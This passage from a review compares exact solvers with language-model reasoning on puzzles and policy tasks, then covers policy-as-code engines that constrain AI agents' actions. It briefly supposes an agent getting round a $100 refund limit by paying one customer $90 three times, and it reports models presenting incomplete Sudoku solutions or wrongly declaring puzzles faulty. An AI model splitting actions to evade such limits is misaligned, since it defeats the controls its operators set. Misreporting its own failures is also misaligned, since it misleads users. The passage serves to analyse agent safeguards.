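An and colleagues give an example in which a solver did better than two Claude models. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says that isn't enough money. The admission fee is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but then pay a $10 processing fee, and with 10% tax the visit costs $35.75. However, visitors who accept a smaller discount of 25% can pay part of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar. The fee, including processing, is then $38.13, but credits covering $15 of it cost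 only $9, so the total with tax is $35.34. The solver found this option. Both Claude models, one in its reasoning mode, missed it and accepted the chatbot's answer.

The solver's answer still depends on how the policy is translated, though. The policy applies the tax to the "final expense", which in Amazon's version means what the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the fee of $38.13 instead, with everything else unchanged, the visit would cost $35.94 and the chatbot would have been right. The solver searched the options better than the language models did, but it couldn't determine what the tax rule meant.

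*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests how well written reasoning works under distribution shift. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the task, the length or the format. They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. Because they controlled the training data, they knew exactly which test cases were new, which is hard to establish for a commercial model. But the artificial setup also limits the conclusion, since commercial models learn from far more varied text and may handle changes that a model trained on a narrow artificial task cannot.

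Puzzles allow a rough test of released models. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) collects Sudoku variants with unusual extra rules, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 15% of them without help. Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, described a typical failure in which a model places digits that fit together locally, runs into a contradiction near the end, then presents an incomplete solution or declares the puzzle faulty. An exact solver would go back and try another digit, but somebody would first have to translate each puzzle's rules into a form it can use.

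Kong and colleagues cite a score of 33% for GPT-5 on 100 of these puzzles. According to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI benchmarks, GPT-5 still led on the 9×9 puzzles in March 2026, with 25.7%. In June, the newsletter listed GPT-5.2 as the best of 51 models on the Sudoku puzzles of another benchmark, Pencil Puzzle Bench, with 20% when asked directly for a solution. Min (2026), in *Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest*, is more positive and reports that several AI agents can already solve surprisingly complex number puzzles. But if an agent solves a puzzle by writing and running a program, its success is evidence for exact search rather than for written reasoning.

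Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores probably understate what language models can now do.

### Rules for what agents do

Language-model agents can also act, for example by issuing refunds or sending emails. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) notes that developers usually include the policy for such actions in the model's instructions, but the model might not follow it. The alternative is to translate the policy into code or logic that runs outside the model.

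*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) does this with Cedar, a language for access rules. A language model translates the agent's instructions and tool descriptions into Cedar rules, and a separate engine applies them while the agent works. A parser checks the rules for errors such as contradictions, but a language model again judges whether the rules mean the same as the instructions.

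If every action has to pass through such an engine, the agent can't carry out an action that the rules forbid, however unfamiliar the task is. This is the same validity guarantee as before, but it can be more useful here than in driving because some rules depend only on the action itself. The engine needs only the amount to enforce a limit of $100 per refund, and it reads that exactly from the agent's request, so there is no perception step to go wrong. Amazon's checks don't provide this protection by themselves, because they only report findings and the application has to decide whether to block an action.

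The guarantee covers only what is written in the rules. Under a limit of $100 per refund, an agent could pay the same customer $90 three times unless another rule limits the total. And if a rule allows refunds only to passengers the airline refused to board, something has to establish that this happened.

Developers often use a language model to decide whether a symbolic condition holds. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a program operates a computer and can choose its next step based on whether the screen meets a condition described in words. The program's structure is explicit, but a model decides from a screenshot whether the condition holds.

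Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, build a whole policy check this way. Strong language models turn the written policy into a Python program, which sends narrow questions to small language models and combines their answers. To improve the program, the strong models generate cases where its verdict is likely to conflict with the policy. Another strong model labels these cases, and the program is revised to match the labels. Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, report the highest average accuracy among the methods they compared on four policy tasks. The program's verdicts also stayed almost the same in repeated tests, whereas reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs.

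Stable verdicts make the system more predictable in the weakest sense, but they can still be wrong. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that relying on a language model's judgement instead of a solver gives up formal guarantees, but their method can handle policies that no solver accepts.
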